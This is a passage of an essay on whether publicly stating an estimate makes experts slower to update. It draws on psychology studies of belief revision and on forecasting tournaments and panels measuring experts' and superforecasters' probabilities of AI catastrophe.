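Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, concluded that personal investment did not undermine updating. That is fair for the kind of investment McDiarmid measured, but wanting a finding to be true is different from having publicly claimed that it is. McDiarmid's study had more than a thousand participants and only 25 experiments, so very few people can have been judging their own work.

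Tetlock's political experts had explained away failed predictions in many ways. McDiarmid tested whether psychologists did something similar by finding fault with a replication after seeing a result they disliked. Before the results were public, a random subset of participants read the plan for each replication and rated its quality, then rated it again after seeing the result. People who had believed strongly in an effect that then failed to replicate were slightly less likely to raise their rating, but the pattern was no longer significant once McDiarmid controlled for their first ratings. They also did not become more likely than others to point to differences between the replication and the original.

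These participants had also predicted how they would respond to six possible results, and they moved at least as far as they had predicted. After discouraging results, their predictions implied an average of 31%, and the actual average was 28%. After encouraging results, the figures were 70% and 80%. So they had undervalued the replications before seeing the results, rather than setting a fair standard and abandoning it when disappointed. This looks more like the general tendency to underreact to strong evidence, which Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found, than like people defending a position.

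People who described themselves as more intellectually humble updated modestly more, by about 5.5 percentage points for each point on the humility scale. Those who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did no better than anyone else.

Feeling like an expert on a question may make people less responsive to evidence about it. In *Time for an Update* (2024), Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz showed 20 hypotheses, such as that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones, to 297 German speakers who had never studied psychology. For each hypothesis, participants estimated the probability that it was true and rated their expertise in the area. They then saw between 4 and 12 study results, displayed as ticks and crosses, and gave a new probability. Schreiner and colleagues had invented the results but told participants that the studies were genuine and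 of similarly high quality.

People who rated their expertise higher gave less weight to the studies, and self-rated expertise was the strongest predictor Schreiner and colleagues tested. The weight was about 0.31 lower at the top of the expertise scale than at the bottom, where a weight of 1 would mean adopting the proportion of supportive studies as one's own probability. If two people at opposite ends of the scale both started at 20% and saw that 80% of the studies supported the hypothesis, the one with higher self-rated expertise would end up about 19 points lower. People also updated more when they saw more studies, but going from 4 studies to 12 added only about 0.10 to the weight.

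The participants' expertise was probably mostly imaginary. They had no training, and Schreiner and colleagues had searched the literature to avoid hypotheses that anyone had already studied. Each person's self-ratings varied a good deal between topics, so the scale measured more than general self-confidence. But because the studies were fictitious, there was no correct final probability, and the experiment can't show that the self-described experts moved too little. Real experts have information that justifies moving less. An AI researcher has far more of it than these participants, but may also have some of their misplaced confidence, particularly about the parts of a p(doom) that depend on politics or economics. If either the information or the misplaced confidence made the researcher slow to update, publishing a number would not be the cause.

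### Predictions made before the result

In Falk and Zimmermann's experiment with peas, people who wrote down an estimate made less use of a later hint. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, found in two studies that a different kind of commitment can have the opposite effect. Participants worked on a difficult set of anagrams and reported how well they expected to do, either before starting or after finishing. Those who predicted beforehand missed by more, and then changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more.

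The likely reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that you had expected it. Suppose someone expects to solve eight anagrams and solves three. If they wrote down their prediction, they have to explain a gap of five. If nobody asks until afterwards, they may sincerely report having expected about four and conclude that they have little to learn from the result. Ebersole's later experiments support this explanation. The extra updating seemed to come from the larger gap between prediction and outcome, not from people misremembering their original ratings of their verbal ability. The effect was strongest among people who tested their predictions directly, and the amount of updating was related to how valid people thought the task was.

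In Ebersole's final experiment, on scientific evidence, some participants committed to an evaluation of new studies before learning the results. Their initial beliefs no longer predicted how favourably they judged the evidence, and they updated more. The psychologists McDiarmid tested for this bias had also rated the replications before seeing the results, which may be one reason they showed so little of it.

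People who predicted beforehand may have reacted too strongly to their results, since a single set of anagrams is weak evidence about verbal ability. Ebersole varied when people committed themselves but not whether they had an audience, so the experiments don't show what happens when a prediction is public.

These studies suggest that what people commit to matters. People in the pea experiment committed to an answer that later information could only challenge. Ebersole's participants committed to a prediction they were about to test, or to a judgment of how good the evidence was. A p(doom) of 10% is much more like the pea estimate. It includes no prediction for the next year, so whoever stated it can look back on almost any year of AI news and feel it was roughly what they expected.

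### Whether science waits for funerals

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win acceptance because their opponents die, not because the opponents are persuaded. If that is generally true, publishing an estimate might keep an expert from ever revising it.

The philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested Planck's remark in 1978 on the reception of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They compared the ages of British scientists who accepted evolution within ten years of the book's publication in 1859 with the ages of those who still rejected it. The holdouts were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Among those who accepted evolution, older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones. Age is only a rough measure of commitment, since many older scientists had never written about where species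 come from.

A much larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), seems to support Planck. After a leading life scientist died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with them published markedly more. In the 2015 version, which covered the subfields of 452 scientists, the increase averaged 8.6%. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

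This is good evidence that eminent scientists can hold a field back, but the study counted articles and did not measure beliefs, so the star might have updated well. Outsiders may have stayed away because the star's circle reviewed their papers, controlled the grants or seemed unwelcoming. Azoulay and colleagues report that intellectual, social and resource barriers all made entry harder. When the star died, some of these barriers fell and new people came in, which could happen without anyone already in the field changing their mind.

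A stubborn scientist without influence might hold a wrong belief for 40 years while the field moved on, and their death would not affect the publication figures. To detect stubborn belief, researchers would need to know what star scientists thought at several dates and what evidence they had seen.

Gatekeeping could also affect a community's average p(doom). If a well-known expert decides whom to hire or fund, people with different estimates may leave or never join. The average would then hardly move, even if each member updated correctly on what they saw. If the expert later left, new people might arrive and quickly shift the average, and an observer could mistake this for existing members changing their minds.

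### The price of admitting an error

Scientists who hold on to old claims out of fear for their reputation may be exaggerating the risk. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine that an independent laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and had blogged that the effect probably wasn't real. Some imagined that the finding was one of their own that they were proud of, and others that it was another scientist's. In some versions, the original scientist then wrote on social media that they seemed to have been wrong. In others, the scientist questioned the replication and stood by the effect.

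Participants with a finding of their own in mind predicted how other scientists would judge them. The rest gave their own judgment of the other scientist. The 15 questions covered matters such as whether the original research had used questionable methods and whether people would still want to collaborate with the scientist. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more damage, the averages were as follows:

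| | Admits being wrong | Stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Damage participants expected to their own reputation | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Damage in participants' judgment of another scientist | 2.09 | 2.38 |

People expected much harsher treatment than they said they would give. They also thought better of a scientist who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't, by about half a standard deviation. Admitting the error improved the scientist's professional standing and people's view of the original finding, but made no significant difference to social reputation, such as whether people would want to work with the scientist.

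But the participants didn't generally expect an admission to make things worse for themselves. The 2.85 and 2.90 in the table are statistically indistinguishable. They feared the failed replication itself, whatever they said about it afterwards. The one exception was that they expected an admission to slightly increase suspicion of their other work, whereas among participants judging someone else, an admission slightly reduced it. Fetterman and Sassenberg found it curious that scientists are so reluctant to admit errors if they don't think doing so will harm them.

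One explanation is that people are kinder in a questionnaire than on a hiring committee. Participants reported what they would think of a fictional colleague, and most people like to see themselves as fair. Many also joined the study through Twitter, where supporters of replication were especially active, so they may have valued admissions of error more than other scientists do. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) argues that scientists' fears may be well founded. It cites, among other studies, a survey in which Americans judged a researcher after a successful replication and again after a failed one.

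How conceding affects a person's reputation also depends on who is judging. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which Cialdini and colleagues had people give way in a short argument. Onlookers thought less of the person who gave way, but their opponent thought more of them. An AI expert who lowers their p(doom) after a debate could likewise gain respect from the sceptic they debated and lose it among allies who were listening.

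Revising a p(doom) should be less embarrassing than giving up an experimental finding. New evidence can make an estimate of 10% too low even if the expert who gave it was careful, while a failed replication often raises doubts about how the original scientist worked. But psychologists largely agree that a large, careful replication should count for a lot. People who disagree about AI risk have no test that is as widely accepted, so an expert who changes a number can't point to one result that everyone considers a good reason.

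### Private doubts and the public record

The Loss-of-Confidence Project collected cases of scientists who no longer trusted their own published findings. It began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project invited psychologists to publicly disown one of their central results. They had to take responsibility for a fault that lay mainly in the study's own theory, methods or analysis, and a series of failed replications by other people was not enough to qualify.

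Of the thirteen statements submitted, seven described some form of trying several analyses and favouring those that gave the desired result. Simine Vazire wrote that she had "cherry-picked" results for a paper, cited 740 times, on how well people know themselves. Julia Strand had discovered that an unintended delay in a timer produced her main effect. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers. When Uri Simonsohn showed that a better analysis removed the effect, they published the correction jointly with him.

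These scientists gave up claims they had published under their own names, so a published position doesn't make updating impossible. But they were volunteers, and the project received far fewer statements than it might have. Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. About 12%, or 38 people, described cases that would have met the project's strict conditions. The survey recruited through social media and mailing lists, and scientists with doubts may have been more likely to respond, so the true proportions could be lower.

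Only 17% of the losses of confidence were on the public record. In the other cases, the scientists had changed their minds privately but had not said so publicly, as the reputation account predicts. If a desire for consistency were strong enough to keep scientists from changing their private beliefs, many of these doubts would not have formed.

Reputation mattered less in the scientists' own explanations. Those who had kept quiet about losing confidence in a finding could choose several reasons, and 24% chose worry about how others would see it. This may be an underestimate, since vanity is hard to admit even anonymously. A third were concerned about their coauthors' feelings, and a quarter said they had no suitable place to publish a correction. Another reason, chosen by 46%, was that the finding had attracted too little attention to make disclosure necessary. Few experts with a well-known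 p(doom) could say the same.

The most common reason for saying nothing, given by 68%, was that they weren't sure enough of their doubts. An AI expert who no longer trusts an old estimate of 10%, but doesn't yet know whether 5% or 30% would be better, has the same reason to stay silent, and journalists will keep quoting the 10%.

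## Confidential forecasts of AI catastrophe since 2022

If publicity makes experts slower to revise their probabilities of AI catastrophe, they should revise them more readily in studies that report only group figures, because journalists can't quote an individual's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has run two such projects. In the first, in 2022, experts and superforecasters debated for four months, but their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI remained far apart. In the second, the institute has surveyed a panel of experts every month since 2025. Panel members have raised their expectations of AI's impact, but the institute doesn't appear to have asked them the same question about catastrophe twice.

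### Four months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first gave their forecasts in private, before seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

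The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. They scored forecasts for dates up to 2030 against actual outcomes, and for later dates they rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

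Tournament participants often didn't know whom they were arguing with. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". The institute published medians and extracts from the teams' written summaries, so someone who halved their p(doom) risked little embarrassment outside the tournament. But teammates could connect a forecast with a username they had been debating for weeks. The later stages were therefore not fully private, though they were much more private than stating a probability in public.

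The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
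| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

### How far the two sides moved

In the private first stage, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%, so the gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. It narrowed much less in relative terms. The experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times, and the gap in log odds shrank by only 18%.

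Both groups lowered their estimates, which moved the superforecasters further from the experts' original estimate. The gap still narrowed because the experts lowered theirs more. The experts' drop from 6% to 3% is the right response to evidence that is about half as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The superforecasters' drop is the right response to evidence that is about three quarters as likely if extinction is coming.

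The experts' median p(doom) halved in four months, which would be a substantial revision for one person, but a median can also fall because people drop out. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the first-stage median included people who later left, and the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. Karger puts little weight on the change. He says news during the tournament may have reassured some experts, and he distrusts the statistical test because it treats forecasts as independent. He calls persuasion "largely a wash", and according to the institute's announcement, few minds changed even among the most active participants.

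*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for confirming evidence when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. As support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimate does look like a bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who honestly expects dangerous AI in the 2050s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

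Small probabilities are also hard to measure. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. When it asked the same people again alongside a list of rare events and their known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million, though they had learned nothing about AI in between. A follow-up survey showed that several people had picked the lowest number on the list. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them would probably be smaller, but the institute hadn't tested this at the time of the interview. Until someone does, it is hard to know whether a fall from 0.5% to 0.38% reflects any change of belief.

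### Participants' complaints

The debate may have been too poor to change anyone's mind. McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complains in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, asking participants to focus on at least 15 each and encouraging them to look at more. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few important disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought discussion had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks.

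The website made discussion harder. Participants had to search many pages for new comments, and often entered forecasts in the wrong order, which hid those forecasts from their teammates. One participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wanted to set up calls, and doubted that anyone could resolve such complicated disagreements in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

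McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent AI progress as the latest hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He made progress with one person, who doubted that a machine could understand causality, by referring them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post believed he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misunderstandings of the questions. Since the superforecasters' median fell, others must have lowered their estimates or the effect must have been small.

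Participants did make large revisions on other subjects. McCluskey raised his estimate of the chance of extinction from causes unrelated to humans from 0.01% to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count. AI experts also cut their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million. That median may depend on very few people, since only two AI experts answered a similar question about computing power. McCluskey's colleagues may also have persuaded the experts to abandon a better forecast, since by mid-2023 he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a model that the AI company Anthropic was planning.

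These examples suggest that the format allowed people to change their minds when they encountered considerations new to them. Participants who had followed the debate about AI extinction for years would have encountered fewer new considerations. A smaller project in 2023 gave people much more time and structure to examine their disagreements about AI.

### Thirty-eight answers

Predictive accuracy might settle a disagreement that debate can't. If one side repeatedly made better predictions about AI, forecasters who saw this would have a reason to move towards its p(doom), and the other side would risk its reputation for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) tested whether one side had predicted better, using the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, counting each forecast date as a separate question.

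Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The participants gave these average probabilities to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
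| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so someone who underestimated that progress would have been wrong four times for much the same reason. The combined likelihood ratio therefore favours the experts by far less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

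On other subjects the experts did worse. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

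The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their long-run estimates of risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. For now, this weakens the hope that track records will settle the dispute over p(doom). But the accuracy score is only a rough guide to judgment about AI, because it covers just 38 questions and includes topics such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons. A longer record limited to AI might still show which side forecasts better.

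Karger had predicted such an inconclusive result a year earlier. People who disagreed about extinction had given surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so the outcomes could do little to show which side was right. He compared the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve. Two people can expect nearly the same AI systems in 2025 even if they expect completely different ones in 2060.

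People can also agree about AI progress and still disagree about what it will lead to. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Even if they had been certain that AGI would arrive by then, their median would have been lower than the AI experts' unconditional median, which was 2% in this smaller sample. A superforecaster who was astonished by the Olympiad result and moved from 0.2% to 0.4% might therefore have updated as much as their own assumptions required.

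More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but only on how fast AI would develop. The tournament can't show how its participants responded to the surprises since 2022, because they stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

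### A panel that answers every month

The institute's second project can track such responses. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, alongside groups of superforecasters and members of the public. The institute knows who gave which answer, but it reports group figures and quotes panelists without naming them.

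In the first survey, or wave, in summer 2025, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is comparable to agriculture; and level 10 to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gave that person an expected level. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated the question.

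The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

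Unlike in the tournament, superforecasters moved towards the experts, closing about half of the gap between the two groups' averages. They did so without any organised debate, so new evidence about AI may have done more than argument to bring the groups together. The Olympiad result came while the first wave was still open. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so a few lucky solutions could have made a large difference, but the forecast was still four years too slow.

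The superforecasters had expected less of AI than the experts had, so the same news should have surprised them more. Their larger revision therefore doesn't show that they update better. The figures also can't show whether either group revised its forecasts enough, because nobody had recorded the panelists' likelihood ratios.

About 74% of participants ended within one level of their first answer. Some of them may still have changed their minds considerably, because most of the probability was on only a few levels and a change of 0.9 levels would be large. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. The large drops are puzzling after a year of surprisingly fast progress. Some of these people may have had good reasons, but others probably forgot their first answer and worked out a new one. Many individual changes were therefore larger than the small rise in the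 average, because the rises and falls partly cancelled out.

A higher level on Silver's scale doesn't imply a higher p(doom), since electricity and agriculture were not catastrophes. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, did include a question about catastrophe, defined as in the tournament as the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI in two scenarios. With slow AI progress until 2030, they were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

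Comparing these figures with the tournament's 12% by 2100 doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the tournament asked different people a question that didn't depend on how fast AI progressed. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI catastrophe a leading concern. The panel's experts also include economists and industry leaders.

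The Forecasting Research Institute didn't present the ninth wave's question as a repeat, and no catastrophe question appears to have been asked twice in the published results. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, which covered possible benefits such as longer lives and faster growth. Even the question about Silver's scale has produced only one revision per person, which is too few for Nordhaus's test for slow updating because the test needs at least two.

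### An evening at Harvard

In a study from March 2026, people gave anonymous probabilities of AI catastrophe before and after hearing arguments about it. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at an event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 people who completed both surveys, out of an audience of about 180.

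The median answer rose from the 40 to 60% band to the 60 to 80% band, and the mean rose by about six points to 56.9%. How much people moved depended heavily on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Same band | Lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
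| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so those who knew more had about as much room to raise theirs. They answered anonymously, so a wish to protect a public number can't easily explain their behaviour. The simplest explanation is that they had heard the arguments before. A 13-minute summary would contain almost no new evidence for someone who had read the book, so leaving their estimate unchanged would be correct.

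The pattern among experts is less certain because they rated their own expertise and only two of the ten changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate a counterargument, such as the possibility that training on human writing makes language models easier to align with human values. Chance could also explain why two people lowered their estimates. The survey used bands up to 20 percentage points wide, so a change from 42% to 58% would not appear in the results.

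Some of the newcomers' increase may have come from politeness or social pressure. Soares, one of the study's two authors, was also the speaker whose arguments it tested, and the audience had just listened to him for an hour. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, so some may have snapped back to their earlier estimates, like Tetlock's elastic bands.

### Stubbornness without a published number

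These studies show that experts and superforecasters can hold on to an estimate of AI catastrophe even when nobody will publish it under their name. Publicity therefore can't be the only reason these estimates change slowly, and the debate would probably converge slowly even if every AI expert kept their p(doom) private.

The superforecasters provide the clearest evidence. Many had no professional reputation tied to a view of AI, and they had excelled at revising their forecasts in earlier tournaments. Yet after months of argument with people who put the risk about ten times higher, their median forecast fell slightly. However, they had some attachment to a position. They shared an identity as accurate forecasters, and Karger says three declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks. Those who joined may have been the most open to worrying about AI.

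Even without publicity, commitment could still have slowed participants' updating. Everyone in the tournament and the Harvard study recorded a number before the debate began. If writing down an estimate makes people want to stay consistent with it, as Falk and Zimmermann concluded in 2018, they were all already committed. None of the studies included a group who heard the arguments without first giving a number.

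The confidentiality of the 2022 forecasts may also have come too late for many experts. The tournament's organisers selected experts partly for their publications, and an employee of the institute commented that most already had considered views on the topics. Some had taken public positions on AI risk. An expert who had argued for years that AI could destroy humanity, and had built a career on preventing it, might find it hard to forecast 0.4% even under an anonymous username.

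Well-founded confidence could explain the tournament's results without any reluctance to contradict earlier statements. The tournament can't separate these two explanations because the experts who knew the most had probably also said the most in public.

The monthly panel could begin to separate them by repeating a catastrophe question. The institute could then compare panelists who had published a p(doom) before joining with panelists who had not but who had similar experience and first answers. If both groups changed their confidential answers by the same amount, it would be hard to argue that publishing a number had made experts slower to change their beliefs.

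## Adversarial collaboration, in psychology and on AI risk

Karger and colleagues report that months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not materially change either side's views. The two sides had also never agreed on what evidence would settle the argument. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree start by agreeing on that evidence. They choose tests or questions that could separate their views and say beforehand what each result would mean, so they commit to a rule for changing their answer as well as to the answer itself.

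In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people who disagreed about the risk of AI catastrophe. They disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start, but they recorded what should change their minds, which people who publicly state a p(doom) rarely do.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". Scientists who disagree usually publish critiques and replies, each defending a published position in front of their colleagues. Kahneman wanted them to run the next experiment together instead, and wrote in 2003 that this would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had used the method before he named it. They disagreed about whether it matters that people help to set their own goals, and in 1988 they published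 experiments they had designed jointly.

A collaboration typically begins with each side showing that it can describe the other's position fairly. This step narrows some disputes, because the two sides have been using the same word for different things. The two sides then design a study, write down what each theory predicts, and agree to publish whatever they find. Many projects have a neutral arbiter, who settles disputes about the design and may analyse the data. The opponents then write a joint paper, which can list the points on which they still disagree. For example, Kahneman's 1998 paper with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, on what people regret, is subtitled "A debate and partial resolution".

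Writing down the predictions should make it harder to explain away a bad result. The political experts Tetlock studied decided that the conditions for a prediction hadn't been met only after it had failed. Someone who agreed beforehand that a test was fair can still claim this, but their opponent can point to the written agreement.

### What the adversaries reported

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had tried the method whether it had changed anyone's mind. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects took part, mostly by questionnaire. Three of the 29 had been arbiters.

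About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Many in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

No respondent said the results had favoured the other side. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Perhaps the scientists whose theories did badly didn't answer the survey; otherwise, some respondents were interpreting a jointly designed study in their own favour.

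The 34% is weak evidence about updating. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a person could answer yes because only their opponent had. Participants had to rely on memory because nobody had recorded their beliefs beforehand. Isch and colleagues also had no standard for how far anyone should have moved, whereas McDiarmid had one for psychologists reading replications. One arbiter had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but thought the results so far hadn't justified it. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the sample left out the worst experiences, which may help explain why 27 of the 29 said they would do it again.

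Some of the survey's advice assumes that people with a public position are harder to persuade. Participants recommended including junior researchers, who are often less committed to existing theories. Isch and colleagues suggest that where a theory's main advocates refuse to take part, a project could recruit people more loosely connected to them. The assumption is plausible, but the survey didn't compare how much leading advocates and their junior colleagues had changed their views.

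### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

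Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Many public p(doom) figures cover much milder outcomes.

Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. A moderator led most of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The published report uses aliases for everyone, so participants had to defend their probabilities to one another but not to the public.

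| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log odds. Six concerned people lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so on average they did not move towards the concerned group.

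GPT-4 came out in March 2023, shortly before the project began. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response to AI risk from policymakers and the public. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

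These explanations suggest that argument changed few minds, but they may understate its effect. One of the three people who credited policy went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation". Sceptics had argued throughout that society would respond to the danger, so the debate may have prompted that thinking. The project had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, which would have helped isolate the debate's effect.

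### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might disagree. The simplest was that they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, as some critics had said of the 2022 tournament. To test this, the researchers asked all participants at the end to list the three best arguments on each side. The lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and sceptics knew that the concerned group saw AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals people intend) as an unsolved technical problem.

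In one part of their report, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a failure to engage, and in another they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without having felt its force, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

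Assuming that a particular event had happened by 2030 mostly didn't bring the groups much closer to agreement, so different expectations about the next few years probably weren't the main source of their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair.

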